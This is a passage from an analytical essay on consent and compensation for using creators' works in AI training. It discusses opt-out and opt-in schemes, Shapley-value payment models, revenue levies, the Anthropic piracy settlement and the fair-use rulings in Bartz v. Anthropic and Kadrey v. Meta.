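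A writer who posted a story in 2012 did not tacitly agree to AI training by publishing it. Nobody had asked her whether her work could be used that way, and she couldn't have guessed that the question existed.

A lack of consent doesn't by itself show that training wrongs creators. Someone admiring a house from the street doesn't need the owner's consent. Training without consent wrongs a novelist only if she had a say over that use, and the labour and personality arguments support giving her little say over what others learn from her books. Another possible basis for that say is the terms on which people share their work.

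### What the works were shared for

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that information carries the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects the doctor to tell the nurse but not her employer. Spiekermann, Slavny and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data Justice*, make a related point about public data. The people who supplied it did not and could not anticipate that it would train AI, so, other things being equal, it is permissible to charge AI companies for heavy use. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze draws on both and argues for consent as well as payment:

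1. Artists share their work under customs about what others may do with it.
2. Those customs let other people enjoy the work, learn from it and take inspiration from it.
3. No custom covered collecting pictures in bulk to train AI.
4. So developers needed explicit consent to do that.

Goetze compares artists to Facebook users, who posted news for their friends and found that the company was using it to target advertisements.

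The last step is weak, because the lack of a custom permitting something doesn't mean that custom forbids it. Goetze, following Spiekermann and colleagues, answers that people generally may not take information from others, and gives the example of secretly copying someone's notes. But notes are private, and the presumption for a published book is that people may take information from it. When a scholar first fed a novel into a computer to find out who had really written it, no custom covered this, but hardly anyone would say that the scholar needed permission. The argument is much stronger for work that people share with a limited circle, such as a draft posted to a critique group.

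A new use can break an old custom by defeating the purpose people had in sharing, even if nobody imagined that use when the custom arose. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media and other sites to build a face-recognition tool, which police forces then used. The photographs were publicly visible, and no custom specifically covered face recognition. But people had posted them for friends and strangers to look at, and the company used them to let the police identify anyone.

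It is less clear that training defeats the purpose of sharing art. Artists post their work to find an audience and take part in a common culture. A model that helps a child draw a horse doesn't interfere with that purpose, but one that produces so many imitations that people have trouble finding the artist's own pictures does. So the custom of sharing art gives artists a fair complaint about some uses of a model, but it doesn't clearly rule out training.

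Since 1994, website owners have had a recognised way to ask crawlers to stay away, and search engines that copied pages sent readers to the original sites. A developer whose crawler ignores a request to stay away breaks a custom much older than generative AI.

A custom doesn't end just because some people keep breaking it. If a few households dump their rubbish in a wood for years while everyone else protests, the village hasn't come to accept dumping. Creators haven't come to accept training either, although developers could reply that the custom has changed because everybody now knows they train on whatever they can find. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% of whom said developers must ask permission. The body that collects songwriters' royalties there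 published the poll, so the respondents had rights to protect, but a custom among creators depends on what such people expect.

Someone who posts a story in 2026 knows about AI training, so for new work it matters much more whether she had a real chance to refuse and whether developers heeded a refusal.

### Five ways of asking

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) takes its standards for consent from medicine and European data protection law. Valid consent is informed, meaning the person understands what she is agreeing to, and specific to a purpose. It is also freely given, meaning she could have refused without serious consequences, and she can later withdraw it. For creative work, the person who agrees must also be entitled to do so.

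| | Informed | Specific | Free to refuse | Able to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform terms | Seldom | No | Only by leaving the platform | Not from a trained model |
| Publisher's licence | The author may never hear of it | Depends on the contract | The publisher decides | The publisher decides |
| Opt-out | Only for those who hear of it | Usually all or nothing | Yes, if developers obey | For later models |
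| Opt-in | Yes, if the request is clear | Usually all or nothing | Yes, unless her job depends on it | For later models |
| Choices by kind of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, if developers obey | For later outputs |

*Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, criticises getting permission through consumer contracts. Adobe once changed the terms for its design software to say it could access customers' work "through both automated and manual methods". Customers thought this allowed AI training and protested until Adobe said it had no such plans and added an explanation to the terms. Somebody who joined Facebook in 2007 can't have agreed to generative AI in particular. Mantia adds that people constantly post things they don't own, and a fan who uploads an illustrator's picture can't consent on the illustrator's behalf.

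Employees may understand a request and still be unable to refuse it. A software engineer in Canada told Kyi and colleagues that the company owned its staff, "so we can't really tell them they can't use our code for training". An engineer in Germany saw nothing to refuse, because the company had paid for the code and owned it.

In ordinary book publishing, the author keeps the copyright and sells the publisher particular rights, so the publisher can license a book for AI training only if the contract covers that use. A contract from 1998 is unlikely to mention it. If an author has transferred all her rights, the new holder normally does the licensing, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* notes. A developer that pays such a holder in good faith has asked the right party. If a publisher interprets an old contract too broadly in order to sell a licence, the author's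 grievance is mainly against the publisher.

The digital rights group EFF shares Craig's worry that publishers would benefit from a new right over training. It quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who compares such a right to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which the bully will take. This is a good objection to relying on copyright holders to speak for creators, but it doesn't show that creators' own consent is irrelevant.

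### Opting out and opting in

An opt-out system treats creators who say nothing as having agreed. When the music library AudioSparx agreed to let Stability AI train on its catalogue, it allowed its members to withhold their music, and 10% did. In July 2024, only 16% of the 100 most-visited sites using Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for much of the web, were blocking AI crawlers. Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns for licensing, compares these figures with the 95% in the poll and concludes that most people don't know they can opt out. Some teachers on the course website Udemy learned of the opt-out only after the deadline had passed.

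Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. People risk nothing by answering a poll, while a site that blocks crawlers may lose visitors from search engines, and website owners aren't the same people as songwriters. But the figures show that developers can't treat the 90% who said nothing to AudioSparx as having approved.

Opting out is also hard work. Newton-Rex has put music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud and half a dozen other places, and articles and sheet music elsewhere. He would have to find them all, then opt out again for every new piece, and he couldn't opt out copies that other people had posted. Developers don't always obey opt-outs either. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, cite research that found hundreds of millions of items carrying copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large collection used for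 training image models.

Critics say that an opt-out system opts creators in by default. This is a fair description, but it doesn't yet show that the default is wrong. Some countries let surgeons take organs from people who died without refusing. People often call this presumed consent, but someone who never thought about the matter hasn't consented. The better defence of the policy is that organs save lives, the dead no longer need them, and anyone who minds can refuse. An opt-out for training is likewise a rule for using work without consent while respecting objections.

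Whether such a rule is fair depends on what the creator was entitled to beforehand, and much of the disagreement about defaults is about that question. If she has a consent claim, an opt-out is like letting a neighbour borrow her car whenever she forgets to leave a note on the windscreen. If she has none, an opt-out gives her more than she was owed. For general models, the novelist has no consent claim under any of the accounts of ownership, so an opt-out is defensible if it meets Simmons's conditions. She would need to hear about it before training starts and have one simple way to refuse every developer without disappearing from search results. Existing schemes fall far short of these conditions.

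Opt-in avoids these failures, but hardly anyone who agrees to the use of her work to train a general model can know what she is agreeing to. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who lets a company use his recordings for audiobooks. The resulting model could generate his voice endorsing a politician or reading out hate speech. Creators' willingness can also change as models improve. A programmer told Kyi and colleagues that he didn't mind the use of his code while the tools were weak, but would be far more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job prospects.

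Hutiri and colleagues at Sony's AI laboratory want creators to decide separately whether a model may train on their work, what users may ask it for, and where users may publish the results. For example, a songwriter might allow classroom use and forbid advertisements. When a user asked for a song in her style, the system would check the request against her conditions before generating anything, and would refuse by default.

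This solves the voice actor's problem, at least while the developer keeps control of the model. It also works for famous artists, whom users ask for by name. It does little for the novelist in Case A, because whatever the model learned from her about dialogue affects its answers to people who have never heard of her, and there is no request for her work to check.

### Changing one's mind

The medical standard fits AI training worst when creators want to withdraw their work. Google told France's competition authority that its opt-out "is only valid for the future" and that it could not remove sites from models already trained on them. Even a prompt refusal takes time to have an effect. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, so a writer who objected in between would still have seen a model trained on her work come out. Nobody can recall a model whose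 weights the developer has published. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's output, so a work can influence the new model even after they remove the work from the corpus.

Pistilli and Trevelin treat the permanence of training as a basic failure of consent. They have a strong case for personal data, but people make many valid agreements that they can't undo. An author who sells a film company the right to adapt her novel can't take the film out of cinemas when she comes to dislike it. Even in medicine, a patient who leaves a drug trial can stop the treatment but usually can't make the researchers discard results they have already analysed. Consent to training requires that the creator know beforehand that it is permanent. If she later changes her mind, the developer can and should leave her work out of the next corpus.

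### Galleries and cameras

James McIntyre prefers his second argument, which does not rely on rights over learning, to his argument from freedom of thought. As Bozenhard sets it out, the owner of an art gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photographs. Similarly, the owner of a website may let people read its pages in an ordinary browser but forbid crawlers that collect material for AI. The rule easily passes the human-learning test, since it restricts a copying machine and leaves every visitor free to learn.

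Atkinson (2025), in *In the Mood to Exclude*, makes a similar legal argument. He argues that a website is its owner's personal property, separate from the works on it, and that courts have wrongly dismissed trespass claims against scrapers when the scraping did not damage a server.

A crawler sends a request and the website's server sends back a copy, so the site is more like a person handing out leaflets than a gallery admitting visitors. But that person may still refuse to give someone a leaflet, and anyone who uses a disguise to get one has cheated. Some crawlers do the equivalent by posing as other crawlers that the site admits.

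Perault worries that contracts and technical barriers will restrict access to public information. Camera bans haven't stopped people from learning to paint, so the worry seems exaggerated for one writer's website. It is more convincing for a platform that holds the posts of a hundred million people and can sell or refuse access to all of them.

Bozenhard's objection to McIntyre also concerns the platform. McIntyre wants to show that creators may restrict how machines copy their work, but the right he defends belongs to the site's owner. McIntyre replies that creators can sometimes bargain with owners for protection. Bozenhard answers that only a few very famous artists could, since most depend on galleries and platforms for their audience, reputation and prices. The owner may also be the company training the AI, as Meta is.

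Bozenhard is right about this, but the objection limits McIntyre's argument without refuting it. A novelist with her own website is both artist and gallery owner, so the argument gives her what she wants. The argument also applies only inside the gallery. The owner can't stop people photographing a poster of the same painting in the street, and the novelist's website rules don't cover a paperback in a shop.

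### Notices in novels

Some authors who can't control access to their books where they are sold now put a ban on AI training in the books themselves. In *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl checked the copyright pages of fiction published since January 2024 and selling on Amazon's Canadian site around New Year 2025. They found a statement refusing AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers (15%) and 13 of 77 new releases. Self-published authors used one about as often as traditional publishers. The shortest statements simply say that nobody may use the book to train AI. The one in Dav Pilkey's *Dog Man: Big Jim Begins* forbids training without the publisher's written permission, so it doesn't restrict the publisher.

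Brown and colleagues doubt that the statements add anything in law to an ordinary copyright notice, and they quote a comparison with a "Keep off the grass" sign. A publisher once printed a notice in a novel forbidding shops to sell it for less than a dollar, and Macy's sold it for 89 cents. The United States Supreme Court held in 1908 that the notice didn't bind Macy's, because copyright gave the publisher no control over later sales. Morally, too, an author can't gain a power over her readers by announcing it. If she printed a notice forbidding conservatives to read her novel, a conservative who read it wouldn't wrong her.

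A creator's refusal matters even where she lacks the power to forbid the use, because nobody can then excuse it by saying that she wouldn't mind. A guest who asks her friends not to photograph her at a party has no right to the pictures, but a friend who photographs her anyway, for no particular reason, treats her badly. Brown and colleagues urge researchers to respect creators' statements on similar grounds, whatever the law allows.

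The objections behind such notices are strong, at least among writers with little security. Lamb, Brown and Grossman (2024), in *Precarity and Solidarity*, surveyed 137 people who had earned money from fiction and compared 54 who were both queer and disabled with 75 who weren't. The first group's median yearly income from writing was $695.50, against $3,000 for the second, and 72% of the first group expected AI's effects to be very negative, against 52% of the second. The researchers also studied in detail the written answers of 16 people in the first group. All 16 sided with the writers suing AI companies, and even the two least hostile to AI thought developers should pay for the work they train on.

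Lamb recruited people through writers' online groups and a personal social media account, so the survey is a poor guide to how common these views are among novelists, but it is better evidence of why some hold them. Several said they write to tell readers something that matters to them personally, and that they can't afford to do so without control of their copyright. They also feared that publishers would sell their books for training without asking. A literary agent told the researchers that AI clauses were in dispute in most current contracts in her genre.

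### Authors nobody can ask

Copyright in the United States and Canada lasts for seventy years after an author's death, so the books of a novelist who died in 2025 stay protected until 2096. Her heirs can license them, but they can't tell a developer what she thought of AI if she never said. Doctors face a similar problem with unconscious patients and ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. Heirs could try to answer the same question about the novelist, though they also have money at stake.

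Often there is nobody to ask. Old photographs turn up in archives without a name, and the owners of abandoned blogs can't be found. A song may have a singer, a songwriter, a producer and a sampled musician, each with a share of the rights, and one missing heir could block permission. Folk songs may have no individual author, and Hutiri and colleagues point out that the communities that keep them may not regard them as anyone's property. A strict opt-in rule would keep all of these works out of every corpus without anyone having objected. Including them under an opt-out rule seems better for general models, even though nobody is in a position to object, because the chance of wronging anyone is small and leaving the works out would make models worse at representing the past. A developer should still remove a work from its corpus if an heir or a community comes forward.

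### Who should have asked the novelist

In Case A, the novelist didn't consent by publishing, but the developer didn't need her consent. If she printed a refusal, the developer ought to respect it, though this duty would weaken if so many writers refused that the model became much worse.

In Case B, a printed refusal does her little practical good, because a company that takes books from a pirate library is already ignoring her wishes about who may have them. The company also cannot claim that she missed her chance to object, since she had no way of knowing it had her books.

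Case C depends on what she agreed to by posting the stories. She agreed to people reading and learning from them, and arguably to search engines leading readers to them. She neither agreed to AI training nor refused it. If she has marked her website off limits to AI crawlers, McIntyre's argument gives her a consent claim against a developer that scrapes it anyway. If she hasn't, she has no consent claim, but she is owed a workable chance to refuse before the developer trains its next model.

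Consent can work as it should only in Case D, because the developer can tell her exactly what the model is for. They can agree on what users may ask it to write and how long the company may sell it. When the agreement ends, the developer can delete the fine-tuned model without changing the general model it was built on.

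## What payment would be owed, and how to work it out

A developer that wants to fine-tune a model on one novelist's books can agree on a price with her beforehand. If nobody negotiated, someone has to work out the payment afterwards. They have to decide whom the developer should pay, then what it is paying for, and then how to measure the amount, because a good way to calculate payment for a stolen copy can be a poor way to calculate payment for what a model learned from it.

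### Whom to pay, and for what

A developer that takes a novel from a pirate library instead of buying a copy cheats the people who would have shared the price, usually the author and the publisher. The publisher paid for the editing and took the risk that nobody would buy the book, so it has a fair claim to part of any payment for a pirated copy.

The record company's claim to payment for training is weaker. If fairness requires developers to contribute something, they owe it mainly to the people whose work the model learned from, including the session drummer who signed away her rights decades ago. The company bought recordings it could sell, at a price that didn't account for AI.

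Payment for a model's output depends on what the model produces. If it reproduces a chapter of a novel, the novelist and her publisher should split the payment as they split royalties. If a company uses the novelist's name to sell imitations, only she has a claim, because her publisher doesn't own her name.

### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment so far was for copies. In July 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and the owners of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. An earlier ruling had found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and the judge then in charge let other authors and publishers join the case only over the piracy, as the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Fees,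 expenses, administration and small awards to the lead plaintiffs take about $122.5 million, and owners claimed 440,490 titles:

($1,500,000,000 − $122,461,308) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,127 a title

The administrator expected to start paying in the week of 23 November 2026, with a first instalment of $2,203.56 a title.

This figure reflects what each side risked in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) compares it with the usual minimum award of $750 a work. The maximum is $150,000 a work, or about $72 billion for the 482,460 listed works, but the owners could also have lost and received nothing. In exchange for the money, they gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying, including copying for training. They kept any claims over what its models produce and over its conduct from 25 August 2025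 onwards.

The settlement pays nothing for most of Anthropic's seven million pirated copies. Some were duplicates, but a book also needed a standard catalogue number and timely registration with the U.S. Copyright Office to qualify. An author whose publisher forgot to register her book gets nothing, even though she lost as much as any other author. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for this mistake.

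Authors had mixed reactions to the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement. Charles Graeber, one of the three plaintiffs, told NPR that he was proud of the result but had turned down so much work during the case that he was "much poorer for this settlement" (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). Andrea Bartz, another plaintiff, said the technology was being used to try to put authors out of a job. Laura Pritchett, a novelist with four titles in the database, said that even $10,000 wouldn't make her feel good about the use of her work, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Many authors offered $3K from massive copyright settlement* (2025). Her objection is about consent, so a larger payment can't resolve it.

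Owners filed claims for 91.3% of the listed titles, and valid opt-outs covered only 1,802. Most owners evidently preferred the money to a lawsuit of their own, but that doesn't show they thought the amount was enough. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since sued separately.

### The price of a licence

An obvious measure for training is what a willing developer would pay a willing creator. Let *c* be what agreeing would cost her, *g* what the use is worth to the developer, and *b* her bargaining strength, on a scale from 0 to 1:

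price = *c* + *b* × (*g* − *c*)

If *c* is larger than *g*, no price suits both the creator and the developer, and the developer should not use her work. For one novel in a general corpus, *c* and *g* are both close to zero.

The few known prices are low. Cohen (2025), in *Will a Landmark AI Settlement Make Authors Feel Whole?*, says that a university press offered him a licence for one of his books and expected to pay less than $100. Another of his publishers estimated $25 a title for the year. These were not novels, and a bestseller might fetch much more.

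Legal uncertainty probably keeps prices down too, since a company that hopes to train for free won't offer much for permission. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild told NPR that deals are still rare because the big AI companies are all in litigation over training. Meta (2025) argued in court that there was no market for licensing the plaintiffs' books and that none was likely to form. Some deals exist, such as those the AI search company Perplexity has made with the *Los Angeles Times* and *Le Monde*. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that such deals suit only large rights holders, since a blogger can hardly negotiate with every AI company.

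A market price for training licences also doesn't show that anyone needs one. In the case against Meta, Judge Chhabria held that the authors were not "legally entitled to monopolize" the market for these licences, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Frank Pasquale, Thomas Malone and Andrew Ting propose a "learnright", which would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their works for AI training. Developers would have to make a deal with the copyright holder. Under the levies or compulsory licences that other scholars have proposed, they would pay a set fee and need nobody's agreement. Pasquale, Malone and Ting expect the market to produce a fair and reasonable sharing of revenue because AI can learn from so many sources.

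The number of sources seems more likely to have the opposite effect. A developer that can choose among millions of novels has no reason to pay much for any one of them. A learnright would help a writer with a distinctive style, whose books have no substitute, and a pacifist who wants to refuse. For most novelists it would be worth little unless they sold licences through a collective body.

### What one book adds

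A second measure asks how much better the model is because of a particular work. If *v*(*N*) is the value of a model trained on all the works, the simplest version is the loss from leaving out work *i*:

contribution of *i* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Measuring a work's contribution by the value lost when it is removed goes wrong when works can replace each other. Suppose a model can learn to write courtroom scenes from any two of three legal thrillers, and the skill is worth $90. Removing any one thriller doesn't reduce that value, so each one's contribution is zero, although removing all three would lose the full $90.

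The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It imagines adding the works one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

*φᵢ* = average over all orders of [*v*(works before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(works before *i*)]

The three thrillers can be added in six orders. The second one added always contributes the whole $90, and each thriller comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets $30. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes this method for paying copyright owners. This is the only method that shares out the entire value, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to a work that adds nothing, and lets payments for separate products be added up.

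Suppose that a model trained on *n* works is worth $1 billion × log₁₀(1 + *n*). These figures are invented, but the shape of the curve is realistic, because each extra work adds less than the one before. A model trained on ten million works would be worth $7 billion, and removing one work would lower that value by about $43. Paying that amount for every work would come to about $434 million, or 6% of the model's value. Payments set this way leave out the other 94%, so the developer benefits from dealing with writers one at a time.

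The Shapley value divides the full $7 billion among the works, giving each $700, which assumes the developer deserves nothing. Wang and colleagues accept that the developer should keep part of the revenue because training is expensive. One way to set that part is to count the developer as another participant, without whom the works earn nothing. In most of the orders in which participants could join, the developer comes after a great many works, so the formula credits it with about $6.6 billion and each work with $43 again.

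The result changes again if the creators form a single body that can withhold all their works. There are then only two participants, and each gets half because neither can produce anything of value without the other. Each work now earns $350, eight times as much as before, although the works themselves haven't changed. A real body would get less than half, since developers can also train on openly licensed text. Using the Shapley value to work out a fair payment therefore requires first deciding who counts as a participant, which is most of what creators and developers disagree about.

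*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models. This would be at least ten times the cost of the training run for every model, and 300 times for GPT-4. The estimate is good evidence that developers depend on a huge amount of unpaid labour, but it isn't the amount they owe. Most of that text also served other readers and purposes, and one user shouldn't have to cover the whole cost of producing it.

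An exact Shapley value is also impractical to compute, because it requires training a model on every possible combination of works. Four painters have 16 combinations, while for ten million works the number of combinations has about three million digits. Researchers therefore estimate it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) combines three methods: leaving a source out of a small stand-in model, calculating how a slight change in a source's weight would alter the trained model, and randomly sampling some of the orders in which sources could be added. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that need less computation and no training. But *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) warns that such scores depend on the model and the task, and can mislead people who use them for pricing.

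Meta argued in court that none of the plaintiffs' works had economic value individually as training data. According to Futurism's *Book Worms*, Meta's expert found that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, which the expert called no different from noise. The test can't support Meta's conclusion because it is too coarse to tell a worthless book from one worth thousands of dollars. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into money, but 0.06% of the value of a $7 billion model would be $4.2 million.

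### Tracing the output

Instead of valuing the whole model, a developer could share the income from each output among the works behind it. In Wang and colleagues' version, the value of a set of works *S* depends on how much more likely those works make a particular output *x*:

*v*(*S*) = log [*p*(*x*, trained on *S*) ÷ *p*(*x*, trained on public-domain works only)]

share of creator *i* = *φᵢ* ÷ (sum of all creators' *φ*)

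They tested this by fine-tuning a model on different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. When a picture was in one painter's style, that painter got the largest share, and when it blended styles, the payment was divided. In a similar test with text, medical papers got the credit for a medical abstract, while proceedings of the European Parliament got a negative score, which the formula treats as zero.

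The method gave the four painters nearly equal shares for pictures that had nothing to do with any of them. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that it doesn't favour anyone unduly. But the shares always add up to one, so the formula would still pay the painters all of the money set aside for creators, even if their work contributed almost nothing to a picture. To avoid this, the total set aside would have to shrink in such cases.

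Tracing works best for a few large contributors. Wang and colleagues say that very small sources would receive minimal and unreliable shares. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) traces whole music catalogues instead of single songs, and argues that platforms as well as musicians can gain from more precise attribution. It objects to today's flat fees mainly because they ignore how much each catalogue contributes and don't grow with the developer's revenue. *Computational Copyright* (2023) points out that a streaming service has a record of which song it played, whereas the developer of a music generator has to work out which recordings influenced each new piece.

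A novelist whose work is in a general corpus would gain from tracing only when users ask for her by name. Suppose users make 1,000 such requests a year, each bringing in ten cents, and 30% of that revenue goes to creators. Even if tracing gave her the creators' entire share, she would earn $30 a year.

### A levy on revenue

A levy doesn't measure contributions at all. The developer pays a percentage *r* of its revenue *R* into a fund, which divides the money among *W* eligible works:

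payment for one work = *r* × *R* ÷ *W*

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A 1% levy split among ten million works, both figures invented for illustration, would raise $170 million for the quarter, or $17 a work. If revenue held steady, each work would earn $68 a year from this one company, more than twice the $25 that Cohen's publisher expected. Paying every work $3,127 a year would take 46% of Anthropic's revenue. The settlement is therefore a poor guide to what training should cost, since it divided a penalty among fewer than half a million titles.

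A levy suits the claim that creators hold in common. No creator has to prove what her book did for the model, and the revenue grows with the industry. But the fund has to choose how to divide the money. Equal payment for each work would reward people who publish thousands of AI-written novels, and if they raised the number of works to a hundred million, the $17 would fall to $1.70. Payment by volume has the same weakness. Shutterstock, the stock-picture company, divides its income from AI licensing this way, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026). Payment by contribution brings back the problem of measuring what each work did for the model, and it can push out weaker creators. In the model by Luo and colleagues, equal shares keep a creator on a platform even when her work adds little to the AI, but shares weighted by contribution may not keep her there.

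### Small sums and middlemen

Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* argues that payments for training would be tiny because there is so much training data, and that collecting societies or large companies would end up with the money. Its author, Glyn Moody, points to the European Union's rule that news publishers should share with journalists what search engines pay for extracts. Moody says few member states have bothered to implement it.

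The arithmetic above supports the first objection for any single book in a general corpus. But the same levy would raise $680 million a year, enough to pay 13,600 writers $50,000 each. Like the refund to the overcharged painters, the money could go into a shared fund for grants, libraries or pensions. The objection also fails in Case D, where one author's books contribute most of the value.

The Anthropic settlement shows how strong the second objection is. Unless a contract sets a different split, authors and publishers of ordinary trade books each get half of the payment. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half could come to about $21 million. Textbooks have no standard split, and *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (Albanese, 2026) reports that many of their publishers claimed between 85% and 95%. The textbook authors' association told the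 court that a lawyer would probably cost an author more than she could win.

Other publishers claimed half or all of the money for books whose rights had already gone back to the authors, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Several corrected their claims after authors complained, and some blamed the bulk claim form. The false claims were probably due more to bad records than to greed, but an author who didn't check could still have lost her money.

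An equal split between author and publisher is defensible for piracy, which cheats both. It is much harder to defend for training, and a law could prevent it by giving creators a right to payment that they can't sign away. European Union law already gives authors and performers such a right when shops rent out their films and recordings. Lawyers and administrators took only about 8% of the settlement, which suggests that a large scheme needn't spend most of its money on overhead. But the settlement covered books with catalogue numbers and registered owners. Finding the owners of a hundred million blog posts would be far more expensive.

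### The novelist's bill

In Case A, the measures give these sums for her ten novels:

| Measure | Ten novels | Invented figures |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at $25 a title | $250 a year | None |
| Loss to the model without them | $434 in total | The model's value |
| Shapley value, creators bargaining as one body | $3,500 in total | The model's value |
| Tracing of outputs | $30 a year | Requests, price and creators' share |
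| 1% levy on one company | $680 a year | The rate and the number of works |

None of these payments would support a novelist for long. The levy fits her position best because she has only a share in the common claim.

The settlement is a reasonable model for Case B. If all ten novels were on the list, she would receive about $31,270, or half of that if publishers still held the rights. This is far more than ten books cost, but a deterrent has to exceed the purchase price because a developer may never have to pay it. If a book costs $15, a penalty of $3,127 makes pirating it cost more on average than buying it, as long as the developer expects at least a 1 in 208 chance of having to pay. Anthropic's payment came to about $214 for each of the seven million copies, which is still many times the price of a paperback.

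Case C would pay her almost nothing. If a fund paid by length, a 5,000-word story would earn 85 cents a quarter, a twentieth of what a 100,000-word novel would earn. Writers like her would do better if the fund supported free magazines or the websites where they publish.

In Case D the licence formula gives a substantial sum. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the imitations cost her 4,000 sales a year at $5 each, so *c* is $20,000. The developer makes $60,000 a year from the imitations after its other costs, but could have made $15,000 with a model trained on some other good novelist, so *g* is $45,000. Any price between $20,000 and $45,000 leaves both better off, and an even split gives her $32,500 a year. If the developer went ahead without asking, it should pay the full $45,000, because if it owed only $32,500, it would do as well by ignoring her as by making her an offer. If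 *g* had been only $10,000, no price would have left both better off, and the developer should not have built the model.

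## Rules for data: what courts, governments and developers do

Whether the novelist could collect any of these sums depends on where she lives, where the developer trained its model, and how a court there interprets laws that mostly predate generative AI. A few legislatures have written rules for training, while in the United States judges are working them out case by case.

### Five rules and what they cost

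| Rule | Moral account that supports it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of lawfully obtained works | The labour argument, where a model keeps only what the creator took from the common stock | Creators get no share of the gain and can't refuse |
| Opt-out | The argument from consequences, for work that people post free | Creators who never hear of it count as willing |
| Compulsory payment | Fairness | Nobody can refuse, and somebody has to divide the money |
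| Opt-in | The argument from consequences, for models aimed at one creator | Works with untraceable owners drop out, and small developers can't afford to ask |
| Ban | None, for training in general | Creators who want to sell a licence can't |

A general ban has the least support because it would override creators who are happy to take part. Narrow bans are easier to defend. For example, a law could prohibit selling a model that sings in a living singer's voice without her agreement. That would protect her, but it is an opt-in rule with a penalty.

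A country can apply different rules to different kinds of AI training. In many countries, a radio station can play almost any record for a standard fee, but an advertiser who wants to use the same song needs permission. The station plays thousands of songs and depends little on any one of them, while the advertiser wants the public to connect a particular song with a product. Training a general model resembles the station's use, and fine-tuning a model on one author's work resembles the advertiser's.

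### Two rulings in one week

American law has no rule written for AI training, so developers rely on fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative" (does something new with the work); the nature of the work; how much of it the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled separately on three parts of Anthropic's copying. Anthropic had cut the bindings off books it bought, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. He held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy. He also held that the training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave its users infringing copies, and he said that a case with such outputs would be different. But he held that keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was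 not fair use, whatever the company later did with them, and that buying a copy afterwards would not undo the theft. Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated books, but settled the case. Alsup's division comes close to the moral difference between Case A and Case B.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria treated piracy differently. Meta had also downloaded its books from pirate libraries, but he thought courts had to judge the downloads by their purpose, which was training. On this approach, Case B isn't automatically worse than Case A. He left room for a different result if a developer's downloads had helped keep the pirate libraries going.

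Chhabria's main contribution concerns the market. He considered three ways in which training might harm it:

1. The model might reproduce the books. Meta's could produce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when an expert tried to force it.
2. Authors might lose licence fees for training. He rejected this as circular.
3. The model might fill the market with competing works. This is market dilution, and he thought it the strongest argument by far.

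Dilution doesn't require the competing works to resemble anybody's book. Chhabria expected it to affect some kinds of writing much more than others. Famous authors would probably keep their readers, but typical romances and spy novels could lose many buyers to AI-generated ones, and the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed. Since Meta's use was highly transformative, the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market effects, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). They had offered almost no evidence of dilution, so Meta won. Chhabria wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments". The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarizes the holding as "usually not fair use", with fair use found here because of poor lawyering.

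Under most of the moral accounts, the novelist's claim failed because a model trained without her ten books would have done her the same damage. The theory avoids this problem. Courts applying the fourth factor ask what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did, so a developer that trains on millions of books can't defend itself by arguing that each book, taken alone, made no difference to the harm.

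The theory also has a weakness. In Sag (2026), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the lawsuits against OpenAI, the law professor argues that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative harm that falls on authors collectively. The objection is weaker against dilution as a reason for legislation, because a levy could also pay creators whose works were never in a corpus and who therefore can't sue. Sag also disagrees with Alsup about piracy, and would count the source of the copies under market effect instead of treating it as a separate use.

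### The Westlaw headnotes

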